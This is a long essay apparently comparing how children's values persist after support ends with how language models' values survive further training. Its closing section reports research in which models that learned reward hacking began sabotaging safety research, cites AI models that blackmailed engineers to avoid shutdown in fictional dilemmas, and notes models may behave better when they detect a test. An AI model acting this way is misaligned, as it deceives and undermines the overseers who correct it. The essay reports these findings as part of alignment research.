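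Children may learn to lie from being lied to. In some experiments, children lied more to an unfamiliar adult who had first lied to them, and in one of these they also lied more to other people. There is less evidence about parents, and nearly all of it is correlational. Santos, Zanette and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood*, asked 50 female undergraduates which kinds of lie their parents had told them. Women who remembered more kinds also said they lied to their parents more, but this accounted for only 8% of the differences in how much they said they lied. A woman who gets on badly with her parents might both remember more of their lies and lie to them more.

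The children in Liu's study lived in China, where nearly all parents admit to telling such lies, yet the older children lied less than the younger ones. Children's honesty therefore doesn't seem to depend on adults being honest themselves. One explanation is that what parents say and punish matters more than what they do. Another is that children don't notice most of the lies. A third is that children learn the rule adults actually follow, which is that it is wrong to lie for your own gain but sometimes all right to lie for someone else's good.

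A parent's lie can also get in the way of conceptual change. When a child is just starting to understand that death means the body stops working, being told that their dead dog has moved to a farm doesn't help much.

### Modest lies and lies that help a group

Cultures disagree about which lies are acceptable, so comparing them can test whether other people preserve a child's honesty or alter it. Chinese schools teach modesty as a virtue. Ma and colleagues mention that the official third-grade textbook contains a parable about the trouble boasting causes, which children read at about eight, roughly when they begin to recognise modesty as a norm.

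In earlier work by Kang Lee and his colleagues, Chinese children judged characters who had done something good and then denied it. The older children in particular saw these characters as modest and morally good, although they recognised that the characters were lying. Children aged 7 to 11 also sometimes deny their own good deeds, and they do so more as they get older.

Ma and colleagues asked 97 Chinese children, mostly aged six to eleven, and 49 students to compare two people who had each answered two of four questions correctly. In one story, everyone else in the class had got all four right. One of the two people reported her score truthfully, and the other claimed to have got all four right too. In a second story, everyone else had got all four wrong, and the liar claimed to have got none right.

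| | Boastful lie | Modest lie |
|---|---|---|
| Children who would praise the truth-teller more | 99% | 69% |
| Adults who would praise the truth-teller more | 88% | 51% |
| Children who picked out the person who hadn't told the truth | 99% | 86% |
| Adults who picked out the person who hadn't told the truth | 88% | 82% |

Most children and adults recognised the modest lie as untrue, but they held it against the liar much less than they did a boastful lie. Those who identified the modest liar as the more modest person favoured the truth-teller less than the others did. Among children who misunderstood modesty, older ones thought better of the truth-teller than younger ones did, but there was no such increase with age among children who understood it.

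Everyone had judged the boastful liar first, which might have affected how they saw the modest one. So Ma and colleagues gave only the modest story to 76 other children and 49 other adults, and again found that people who understood modesty favoured the truth-teller less. Even so, people in both samples were more likely overall to see the truth-teller as the warmer person.

Children's judgments of lies that help a group differ between cultures in a similar way. In the research Kang and colleagues review, Canadian children rated such lies negatively. Chinese children aged 7, 9 and 11 rated them more favorably than selfish lies, and this preference was stronger among older children.

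Kang and colleagues looked for the same preference in 96 Chinese four- and five-year-olds, who played four rounds of hide-and-seek with a partner. The children lied 2.0 times on average when a wrong guess would win a reward only for them, and 2.7 times when it would win rewards for both players. Two months later, they watched puppets play the same games and were more likely to call an untrue statement true when it had benefited both puppets.

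This last result is odd, and it suggests that a good purpose can affect what a young child counts as a lie, as well as how bad she thinks the lie is. Kang and colleagues attribute the result to the emphasis on the group in Chinese kindergartens. But they tested only Chinese children, and preschoolers anywhere might be happy to mislead a friend if doing so won the friend a prize.

Together, the comparisons suggest that Chinese culture keeps the rule against lying for one's own advantage and teaches children to weigh honesty against modesty and loyalty. Ma's adult participants still condemned the boastful lie, but they didn't think a person who hid her success deserved less praise than one who told the truth about it.

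Consistent with the translation claim, other people do seem to help restate the value, but different communities restate it differently. In de Blanc's terms, they supply different maps $\phi$ from the new concepts to the old rule. A Chinese girl and a Canadian girl could both learn at four that they must never say anything untrue. By eleven, each could be honest by the standards of the adults around her, and they could still disagree about whether a friend who hides her good marks has done anything wrong.

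## Cases in which the support ended or changed direction

Support for a child's values sometimes ends, as when a mentoring programme finishes, a dictatorship falls, or a believer leaves her church. Researchers have followed people for years after such changes, in one case for half a century, so they can detect slow losses that a half-hour laboratory experiment can't. But these cases are harder to interpret than experiments, because most of the people kept some of their old support and many went through other upheavals at the same time.

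### A year with a mentor

The best evidence comes from a trial of Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), a non-profit mentoring programme, in the German cities of Bonn and Cologne. The programme matches primary school children with volunteers, mostly university students, who spend an afternoon a week with them for up to a year. They might cook together, go to the zoo or just talk. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, recruited 590 families that had a low income, a single parent, or no parent qualified to go to university. They offered mentors to 212 of the children, chosen at random, and used the other 378 as a comparison group. The children were nearly eight on average when the programme began, and those who got a mentor had about 23 meetings over nine months.

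The researchers measured how much the children cared about others by combining how many tokens, exchangeable for toys, a child gave to children she would never meet, how much she trusted other people, and how considerate her mother said she was. About four years after the programme, Abeler, Falk and Kosse tested the same children's honesty with one round of the die game that Liu and colleagues used (*Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, 2021). A child who claimed to have guessed the roll correctly got €2.50, more than half of the average child's weekly pocket money.

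| Time since the mentoring ended | Children tested | Children offered mentors, compared with the others | Rough 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after | 494 | Combined score 0.27 standard deviations higher | 0.09 to 0.46 |
| Two years | 411 | Combined score 0.22 standard deviations higher | 0.02 to 0.42 |
| About four years | 394 | 53.5% claimed a right guess, against 64.7% | 1 to 21 percentage points lower |

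Honest children would claim a right guess only one time in six, so both groups cheated a good deal. If every child who guessed right said so, 44% of the children offered mentors lied after a wrong guess, compared with 58% of the others. About a quarter of the children offered mentors never met one, mainly because there weren't enough volunteers, so the effect on those who did was probably about a third larger than the difference between these percentages.

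In the two years after the mentors left, the children's combined score for kindness rose by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and it rose in every group. The mentored children kept most of their lead, which shrank by about a fifth over those two years. The ranges in the table are also consistent with a much bigger loss, but probably not with the loss of the whole lead. In the invented model, where families go on correcting their children as before, a gain from mentoring would shrink by a quarter each month and almost vanish within a year.

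This is evidence against a fast version of the upkeep claim. It is weaker evidence against a slow version, because the children still had parents and teachers who could maintain whatever the mentors had added. For parents, at least, Abeler and colleagues' results make this less likely. Among children whose mothers reported average warmth in their parenting, the offer of a mentor lowered the share who claimed a right guess by 11.5 percentage points. The estimated reduction was about 20 points where parenting was one standard deviation colder, and only about 3 where it was one standard deviation warmer. Four years on, the effect was therefore largest in the homes that offered least of what the mentors had provided. If the effect had depended on warm parents to maintain it, it should have faded most in those homes. But the researchers measured honesty only once, so they couldn't tell whether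 the effect had started out even larger.

The results have other weaknesses. Trust is a belief about other people, not a value. Kosse and colleagues also looked at the parts of the score separately and found that mothers did not rate the mentored children as clearly more considerate just after the programme. A third of the children had dropped out by the time of the honesty test, though in equal proportions from the two groups. Some children may have stayed in touch with their mentors.

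The children were about twelve and a half when they took the honesty test. By then, they had spent several of the years in which Carey places the change to a simple biology without a mentor to restate anything. This doesn't count against the translation claim, because other people could also have helped the children, and nobody measured the children's concepts. The trial bears more directly on the acquisition claim, since it shows that another person can strengthen a child's concern for others. An afternoon a week with a new adult made a difference, even though twin studies attribute little of the variation in kindness at seven to sharing a home.

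### School programmes that fade

Other programmes have less lasting effects. Many schools teach social and emotional learning, which covers managing feelings, getting on with others and making responsible decisions. In 2017 Rebecca Taylor and her co-authors combined follow-ups of 82 such programmes, involving about 97,000 pupils, from six months to 18 years after the programmes ended. The pupils still behaved better towards others than comparison pupils did, but only by 0.13 standard deviations. An earlier review of more than 200 programmes, led by Joseph Durlak, found a difference of 0.24 straight after the programmes. The two reviews cover different sets of programmes, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much the effect faded.

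Emma Hart and her colleagues avoided this problem in a 2024 review by using only trials that had measured effects both at the end of the intervention and later. They found 86 randomised trials, with about 57,000 participants. Over the first six to twelve months, effects on social and emotional skills faded at about the same rate as effects on cognitive skills. After one to two years, both had faded further, and the social and emotional effects had, if anything, faded more. Large effects also faded more than small ones.

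The upkeep claim predicts this pattern. A programme temporarily raises the support a child gets, so when it ends she should slip back to the level that her ordinary surroundings maintain. But "fade-out" refers to the difference between two groups, which can also disappear because the other group catches up. Suppose pupils share four sweets out of ten after a programme, while pupils who didn't take part share three, and a year later they all share four. The effect of the programme has gone, but no child has become less generous. Children in Bonn and Cologne became kinder on average over two years even without mentors, so some of the fade-out in other trials is probably due to the other group catching up.

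Some programmes may also have taught children what to say on a questionnaire, or a technique for calming down, and children could forget either and still care about other people. The Chinese nine- and ten-year-olds who had lessons about other minds lost most of their new skill within six months. The fading of a programme's effects is therefore poor evidence about how long an established value lasts.

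It does make the mentoring result look less typical. Perhaps a year with one attentive adult changes a child more deeply than weekly lessons do. The result could also be luck, since among dozens of trials whose effects fade on average, a few will show a lasting effect by chance. The same children later differed in honesty too, which makes luck less likely, but the two results aren't independent, because any accidental difference between the original groups would affect both.

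### Growing up without a family

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, who were 22 months old on average and had grown up with very little family care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would stay in institutional care and which would go to foster families the researchers had found and trained.

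In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) examined the children at age twelve for callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings. Psychologists regard these traits as a possible precursor of psychopathy. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that children who had lived in institutions showed more of them overall than children who never had.

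The effect of foster care is less clear. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, notes that the two randomised groups didn't differ significantly in their average scores for callous-unemotional traits. However, children left in institutional care were 7.20 times more likely to score above a cut-off for high levels of these traits. Both results could be right if foster care mainly prevented extreme cases and did little for the other children. But with so few children, the ratio can depend on a handful of them, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

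Foster care had a stronger effect on boys. Part of the effect in boys seemed to come from how responsive the caregiver had been to the child's distress at three and a half, but the caregiver's warmth didn't explain it. This is relevant to the acquisition claim because a boy who is comforted when he cries may learn that people should respond to distress, even though the caregiver isn't correcting his conduct.

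These results are almost no help in judging whether children need continued correction to keep their values, because the children entered the study before they were likely to have stable values to lose. They had also missed out on much more than moral teaching, including attention, conversation and a lasting bond with anyone. The two groups also became more alike after random assignment. The researchers didn't interfere when children left institutions, and by about age twelve many of those originally left there lived in some kind of family, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Across both groups, children had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives in an institution. This mixing would tend to make foster care look less beneficial than it was.

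In 1951, the psychoanalyst Anna Freud and her colleague Sophie Dann described six German-Jewish children who had lost their parents to the Nazis as babies and spent most of their early lives together in a ward for motherless children at the Terezin (Theresienstadt) concentration camp. The overworked prisoners who looked after them kept changing. The children were three or four when they came to England in 1945 and moved into a house in Sussex, where Dann and her sister cared for them for a year.

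At first the children hit, bit and spat at the adults, and broke most of the toys. But they refused to be separated from one another, even for a short time, and showed little of the jealousy adults expect between siblings. They took turns without being told, and at meals they seemed to care more about handing food to one another than about eating it. Over the following months they began to treat the adults with some of the same consideration.

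Small children can therefore come to care for one another without a parent to teach them, which is evidence against a version of the acquisition claim that requires parents. Each of the six still had five companions, so the case doesn't show that children can do this without other people. The Bucharest children usually had other children around them too, so company alone can't explain the difference. The Terezin children may have benefited from staying together as one small group, but there were only six of them, they had survived extraordinary trauma, and Freud and Dann had no comparison group. The children were also loyal only to one another at first, and it took new people and new circumstances to extend their kindness to others.

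### German children taught to hate Jews

Between 1933 and 1945, the German state taught children antisemitism. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) notes that racial ideology ran through the whole school curriculum and that children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. After the war, schools and public authorities condemned what they had taught. If an attitude needs public support to last, antisemitism among these children should have declined to the level found in other generations.

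Voigtländer and Voth tested this with surveys from 1996 and 2006 that included about 5,300 people from 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Respondents answered seven questions about Jews on a seven-point scale. They were counted as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of the whole sample met this definition, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended.

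Older Germans were generally more antisemitic than younger ones, so part of this difference could be due to age. After the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were still 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. When they compared this group only with others born before 1950, the difference was 3.9 points. Less extreme opinions also differed, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale in the first comparison and 0.20 points in the second.

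A trace of Nazi schooling seems to have lasted more than fifty years. But we can't tell from the surveys how much of the schooling's effect had disappeared, because nobody knows how many of these children were committed antisemites in 1945. About nine in ten people in the group did not meet the definition of a committed antisemite in old age, and many of them may once have met it.

Some rates of decay are too fast to fit, however. Suppose the excess of 5.8 points was what remained after 55 years of steady loss, with nothing to renew it. If the loss was 3% a year, about 19% of the original excess would be left, so it must have been about 31 points in 1945:

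$$\frac{5.8}{0.97^{55}} \approx 31$$

If the attitude had faded by 5% a year, the original excess would have been about 97 points, so almost every child would have been a committed antisemite. The attitude could not have faded by 5% a month, as in the invented model, unless other people kept renewing it.

Relatives and neighbours may well have kept supporting antisemitic attitudes in private. Voigtländer and Voth found that local differences in these attitudes went back to the nineteenth century. They compared places by how well antisemitic parties had done in elections between 1890 and 1912. In the third where those parties had done best, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites, compared with little more than 2% in the third where they had done worst. In towns where Nazi schooling seems to have worked best, people born long after the war were also more antisemitic, even those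 born after 1975. They had never attended a Nazi school, so they probably learned the attitude from relatives and neighbours, who could also have helped the older generation to keep it. Local attitudes also persisted less after mass migration, which fits this explanation.

Local history also influenced how much effect the schooling had. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that growing up in the 1930s added about 4 points to the share of committed antisemites in places where the early antisemitic parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had averaged 10%. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members in a town made no detectable difference. They infer that schools and youth organisations accounted for most of the effect, since these reached children everywhere. That is plausible, but an influence present everywhere is hard to isolate, for the same reason that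 twin studies can't detect the effect of disapproval of hitting that every child hears.

People born in the 1920s had spent part of their childhood under a democratic government, but they too held more hostile views of Jews on average. What they had learned earlier didn't fully protect them when the adults in charge changed what they taught. This finding best fits the upkeep claim, because it suggests that values may depend on outside support while a person is young. When public teaching reversed again after these people had grown up, they kept some of what they had learned. We can't tell from the 1930s group at what age values become harder to change, because it combines children who were six at the end of the war with adolescents who were fifteen.

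Both generations also differed from later ones in that many had lived through bombing, hunger, flight or the death of a parent, any of which could affect attitudes to other groups. There was also no increase in committed antisemitism among men born in the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and were more likely to die. In support of this, they found that fewer men of that generation from places with more antisemitic activity survived into the sample. Still, having to account for a missing group makes the theory less secure.

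These findings are mainly about upkeep, but they also bear somewhat on translation. A child could keep believing that it is wrong to hurt people while learning to exclude Jews from the people that belief protects. The adults would then have left her value in place but taught her to connect it wrongly to her concept of a person. Restoring the rule in 1945 wouldn't have been enough, because she had never given it up. Someone would have had to persuade her that it covered her Jewish neighbours.

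### People who leave a religion

A person who stops believing in God may lose a central concept and a community at the same time. This is the ontological crisis described on LessWrong, and it tests a value more severely than learning quantum mechanics does. Both the upkeep claim and the translation claim predict some loss of values. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people who have left a religion still resemble believers.

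*People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes research whose first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had once been religious. In all three places, believers rated themselves the most helpful, people who had never been religious rated themselves the least helpful, and former believers came in between.

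People may flatter themselves on questionnaires, so the second study also let its 1,626 participants donate part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer for a few extra minutes of survey questions. Believers gave the most money, followed by former believers and then people who had never believed. But among those who volunteered, believers offered more time than either of the other groups. So the evidence for a lasting effect on conduct is better for money than for time.

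Young also questions the study because the researchers asked about religion first, which may have reminded current and former believers of the generosity that religions expect. Van Tongeren replied that this was unlikely to matter because people had answered so many questions. If Young is right, the study may have measured how people behave just after thinking about religion, rather than how they usually behave.

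An intermediate score is also ambiguous. A former believer might be moderately generous because she has lost half of a strong value, or because she never held it strongly. People who leave a religion are not a random sample of its members. Those less attached to its values may be more likely to leave, in which case a comparison of groups would exaggerate the loss. Some may also leave because they think the religion fails to live up to values they still hold, and the comparison would then make leaving look harmless.

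In their third study, Van Tongeren and colleagues followed 31,604 people in New Zealand through annual surveys between 2009 and 2017. In any given year, people were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose their religion and stop. This suggests that leaving religion doesn't usually end a person's charitable work at once. To find out whether leaving weakens that work, we would also need to know how often volunteers who stayed religious stopped in the same year, because people also give up volunteering for other reasons, such as moving house or having a baby. Young notes that plenty of people in New Zealand volunteer without being religious. Someone may also simply think of herself as a volunteer.

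Other values may be less durable. *Religious Identity and Morality* presents three studies of moral foundations, which are five broad concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. In the first two studies, with 312 and 957 people, believers again endorsed the foundations most strongly, former believers less so, and people who had never been religious least. The researchers report that these values partly persist and partly decay after people leave religion. The upkeep claim predicts this decay, but it could also happen because people slowly work out which of their old rules still make sense without God.

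Concern for a hungry child can survive the loss of God unchanged because it never needed the concept, but a duty to keep the Sabbath is much harder to carry over. If people who leave their religion without joining another community keep the concern but lose the duty, that would show only that some values depend on the lost concept. The translation claim would gain more support if people who join a new community restate the Sabbath as, say, a weekly day of rest with the family, while those without one abandon it. Other people would then probably be helping with the restatement. This comparison would separate the effect of the community from that of the concept, which existing studies do not do.

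### Slow decay and chosen company

Effects faded at different speeds in these cases, partly because the original influences differed. A lesson that slightly improves a child's conduct can lose much of its effect within a year or two. A year of mentoring seems to have made a difference for about four years, and twelve years of state indoctrination made one for half a century. Longer exposure might explain why some effects lasted longer, but so might continued support afterwards, which was probably greatest for the attitudes that whole towns had shared for generations.

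Established values are therefore unlikely to collapse within months of losing one source of support. A slow decline over years is still possible, particularly in childhood, but the evidence is mixed. The mentored children's lead shrank, but by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The German surveys fit either a slow loss with no support or a faster loss that families and neighbours partly offset.

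A person's values can also affect how much support she gets. A girl who cares about honesty may choose honest friends, and a man who volunteered through his church can join a food bank after he leaves it. Both then hear approval for the value from people they chose partly for sharing it. The value might fade if they lost this company, even though it appears to last unaided. Young children have less opportunity to choose their company, since adults largely decide where they live, which school they go to and whom they meet. This might explain why the Germans' attitudes matched the official line when they were children but went against it when they were adults.

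To find out how much chosen company matters, researchers would need to study people who didn't choose their company. Students assigned roommates at random come close. Researchers could measure these students' values before they arrive at university, follow those whose roommates have very different values, and test them again once they can choose whom to live with.

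## Experiments on whether AI values survive further training

Researchers can't stop all correction of a child to see what happens to her values, but they can run a similar experiment on a language model. They can copy a trained model, train the copy on something else, and compare it with the original. Time alone doesn't change a model, because its behavior depends on numerical weights that only further training changes. So for a model, the claim that values need upkeep has to mean that training on other things erodes a value unless someone keeps training that value too.

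### How training shapes a model's conduct

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. In preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For mathematics and code, a computer can often check the answer and give the reward.

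Some of these methods include a penalty for changing too much. Training then maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far their probabilities for the next words differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves old conduct without anyone judging whether that conduct is good. A child would be doing something similar if she checked her behaviour against her own earlier habits instead of her parents' reactions.

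In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the models picked up these stances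 from examples chosen for other reasons.

Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, although one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. They think the stances lasted because the better and worse answers in those datasets differ mostly in style. To test this, they generated pairs with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. One method, direct preference optimization, raised support on immigration by 0.53 when it rewarded the stance the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance when it rewarded that one. Another method, which uses the penalty above, barely changed the model's stance either way. The early stances therefore seem to have lasted because later training either didn't challenge them or kept the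 model close to how it was before.

But a stance on immigration is very different from a lasting disposition to act. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that every model tested expressed somewhat different values when it reasoned step by step before answering, even without further training. So some apparent changes in values may only be changes in how a model answers.

### Training on mathematics and code

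In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its safety training. Elcock, Shen and colleagues tested this more broadly in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). They took four alignment-trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on mathematics problems or programming. They measured 15 aspects of behavior before and after this training, including whether the model refuses harmful requests, agrees with users against the evidence, or accepts being shut down. This gave one comparison per model and aspect, 60 in all, each averaged over mathematics and programming.

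| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Comparisons that showed a change | 18 | 3 |
| Comparisons that showed no meaningful change | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Training on other matters can change a model's conduct, but how much depends heavily on the method. The changes from supervised fine-tuning ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and on average the gains and losses roughly balanced. This looks more like drift than the decay in the invented model of the child, where a value without correction can only get weaker. Drift is still a problem for a developer who wants a model's values to stay the same.

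Elcock and colleagues also tested the models during training. Some scores, including one for agreeing too readily with users, got worse early on and then partly recovered, while the models' internal activity kept moving further from where it had started. Tests run only before and after training would have missed most of this. Unlike the child's value in the invented model, these scores recovered without any correction.

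Adding the penalty to supervised fine-tuning reduced the drift. In the two models tested, the average change fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 2.29 at the strongest setting, though the penalty also undid some improvements. The reinforcement learning already included a penalty of this kind, which could explain part of its advantage, but probably not all of it, because supervised fine-tuning with the penalty still changed the models more than reinforcement learning did.

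The small effect of reinforcement learning is encouraging because developers rely on this training to make models more capable. In the informal report *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim this for other model families. Elcock's models were also small, and large developers use far more reinforcement learning, on tasks that take much longer than a mathematics problem.

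### How much a learner remembers

Whether later training undoes a value could depend on how much earlier experience the learner retains. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study this with a simple mathematical learner that sometimes has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. It learns from how often each choice has earned a reward. Suppose it starts with a count of one for each choice, people then reward it $n$ times for following the rule, and later training rewards it $m$ times for putting the task first. The probability that it breaks the rule is then

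$$p = \frac{1 + m}{2 + n + m}$$

After 100 rewards for following the rule, the learner breaks it about 1% of the time. Ten rewards for breaking it raise this to about 10%, and 100 raise it to 50%. Undoing the habit therefore takes as many rewards as building it did, but a tenth as many make violations ten times as common.

A learner that remembers only its last 50 rewards is much easier to change. After 25 rewards for breaking the rule, it breaks the rule 50% of the time, and after 50 it does so 98% of the time, however long people had trained it before. If unrelated experience took up space in its memory too, the value would fade even if nobody rewarded the learner for breaking the rule. The upkeep claim would then be true of this learner but not of one that remembers everything.

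Language models don't keep counts like this, and it isn't clear which of the two learners they resemble more. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks. How well these networks kept what people had taught them depended partly on how much experience they retained. The researchers don't claim that the same mechanism operates in deployed language models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

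Elcock's training was harmless, but training a model in even one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in other areas too. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, now called emergent misalignment, in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this research, a model that learns to write insecure code, for example, can begin to deceive people or give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

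Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with medical advice. They trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe advice, and its scores on two tests of medical conversation fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three tests of general conduct, which weren't about medicine, also fell, by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid, models first learned about reward hacking, which means getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed such cheating. At about the point when they learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. So reinforcement learning isn't always as gentle as it was in Elcock's experiments, and it can do serious harm when the rewards favour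 bad conduct, even if nobody intended them to.

The training clearly changed behaviour, but it may not have erased the old values. Jagadeesh and colleagues favour an account in which a pretrained model can imitate many characters, post-training brings out a helpful assistant, and bad training then brings out a different character. In support of this, researchers have found that training on bad advice suppresses internal features typical of a helpful assistant. When they reactivated these features, the model behaved better again, which suggests that at least some of the earlier disposition had survived.

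Why a model misbehaves during training also seems to matter. If the training instructions ask for the misbehavior, the model misbehaves less later, when nobody asks it to. MacDiarmid's team used a version of this method to reduce how much cheating led to other misconduct. A model that cheats because it was told to may learn less about how to behave in general, like a child who shares only under threat.

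The damage varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, so what the model had learned earlier still affected where it went wrong.

### Mixing value training into other training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to ongoing correction. They trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave another model the same amount of training, but replaced 5% of it with conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields including health, law and education, and rewarded the model for showing them.

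The model with the value training did better on 44 of 53 tests of its conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically reliable on 30 tests, and the model was reliably worse on three. The capability tests showed no decline. Even when all the value training concerned health, the model did better on 17 of 19 tests about other things, including whether it cheats on programming tasks.

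The feedback seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no reliable improvement on a selection of ten tests. With the original rewards, scores had improved on seven of the ten.

But this doesn't show that the value training prevented a loss, because it compares the two models only at the end of their training. The second could have done better because it kept values that the first lost, or because it learned something the first never had. Only a difference in what they kept would support the upkeep claim. To tell which happened, we would also need both models' scores from before the reinforcement learning.

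A model may also behave better when a situation looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real use of OpenAI's products. The model with value training did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The tests differ in other ways too, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the model behaves better when it detects a test, but it suggests that the improvement in ordinary use would be smaller than the average over all 53 tests. The model with value training also refused more requests, though it still did better on nearly every test when the researchers compared only the questions both models had answered.

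Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the model on bad medical advice. The table compares this model with one that had not yet received any reinforcement learning.

| Fall in score after training on bad medical advice | Model with value training | Model without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| General misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
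| Questions about alignment | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The model with value training also learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to its other conduct. This looks like a value that survives without further support, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the value training because the other model had also missed the ordinary reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's conduct harder to change.

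A fairer comparison used prompts. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from 0.395 to 0.144, and that of the model with value training from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to give careful advice helped both models about equally, so the value training hadn't simply made the second model ignore instructions. This is good evidence that value training made the model harder to prompt into misbehaving, but it doesn't show how long that effect would last through further training.

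### Training values earlier, or explaining them

Developers can also start shaping a model's values earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of machine-written documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and choose well. The researchers then had the models act as an AI assistant and choose between a good and a bad course of action. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents. On questions that no document was written to match, the figures were 40% and 6%.

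Both models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the other model 9%. An early difference between models can therefore last through at least some later training.

The model with the good examples got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the post-training safety examples, which dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while their test questions were about deception and power-seeking. If they are right, the model lost a little of its good conduct where it wasn't corrected, as the upkeep claim predicts, but kept most of it.

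The extra documents didn't have to be included from the start. Models that got them only in the last 1% of training before post-training ended up choosing badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had read them throughout. A model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct. Perhaps a learner needs some concept of what it is doing wrong before it can be corrected.

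But each question had only two answers, and a model can pick the better one without being disposed to act on it. Tice and colleagues didn't test the effect of reinforcement learning, and the extra documents didn't protect their models against emergent misalignment.

Explanations may also help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier research in which AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct improved a model's behaviour in new situations more than examples of good conduct alone, and that some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Hoffman would have expected a similar effect in children whose parents give reasons. However, a model may have learned to produce good reasons that don't guide its behaviour.

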